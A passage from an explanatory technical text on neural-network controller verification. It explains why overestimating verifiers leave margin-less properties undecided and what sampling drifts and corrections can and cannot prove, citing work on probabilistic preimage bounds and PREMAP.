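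At x = 2 the only good correction is −1, and it leaves an error of exactly 1. An exact verifier can confirm this, as it did for the cell [1, 2], but a method that overestimates the error even slightly cannot. Suppose its estimate on a cell is too high by a tenth of the cell's width w. On the last cell [2 − w, 2], its bound for the correction −1 is 1 + w/10, which is above 1 however small w is. Smaller cells shrink the undecided part of the range, but some of it always remains. Choosing corrections at midpoints fails in a similar way. If the pieces of [−1, 1] have width w, the largest available correction has size 1 − w/2, which repairs drifts only up to 2 − w/2.

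False properties do not have this problem. If no correction works for some drift, the smallest error the controller can achieve there is strictly above 1, because u ranges over a closed interval and N is continuous. The same is true of all drifts close enough to it. A search with ever finer cells and ever tighter bounds will therefore eventually refute every false property of this form and prove every true one that has some margin. Only true properties without a margin can remain undecided forever, but a user running the search cannot tell such a property from one that needs more time.

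An engineer who gets "unknown" can check a slightly weaker property, such as an error of at most 1.01 on [−2, 2] or at most 1 on [−1.99, 1.99]. Both have a margin, and either may be good enough for a real machine. If the exact limit matters, exact elimination or an exact verifier with the right corrections can still decide the original property.

### What sampling can and cannot do

Sampling means trying individual drifts and corrections. If a sampled correction works for a drift, that drift has a good correction. If none of the sampled corrections works, another one still might, and a sample of drifts can miss every counterexample. Sampling both drifts and corrections can therefore make a true property look false or a false one look true. Goubault and Putot note that sampling under both quantifiers gives neither an inner nor an outer approximation in general.

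The result is stronger if the engineer samples only the drifts and uses a verifier to search for each correction. A single unsatisfiable query then refutes the property, because it shows that a drift has no good correction. If 1,000 randomly chosen drifts all have one, the engineer can be 99 per cent confident that fewer than 0.5 per cent of drifts lack one. But on the range [−2.001, 2.001], where the property is false, only about 0.05 per cent of drifts are counterexamples, and 1,000 random samples miss them all 61 per cent of the time. The confidence also depends on the distribution the engineer samples from, which an adversary who can choose the drift need not follow.

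Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, accept statistical guarantees because computing provable preimage bounds is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Their method trains random decision trees to find candidate regions of inputs that satisfy an output property, then refines these regions with further samples. The guarantees limit how much of a region may violate the property. Because a region may still contain violations, projecting it onto x proves nothing about any particular drift.

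Using sampling only to guide a proof does not make the proof unsound. PREMAP uses random points to estimate which region would benefit most from being split. A poor estimate slows PREMAP down, but the regions it returns are still correct because it proves them correct using only the linear bounds.
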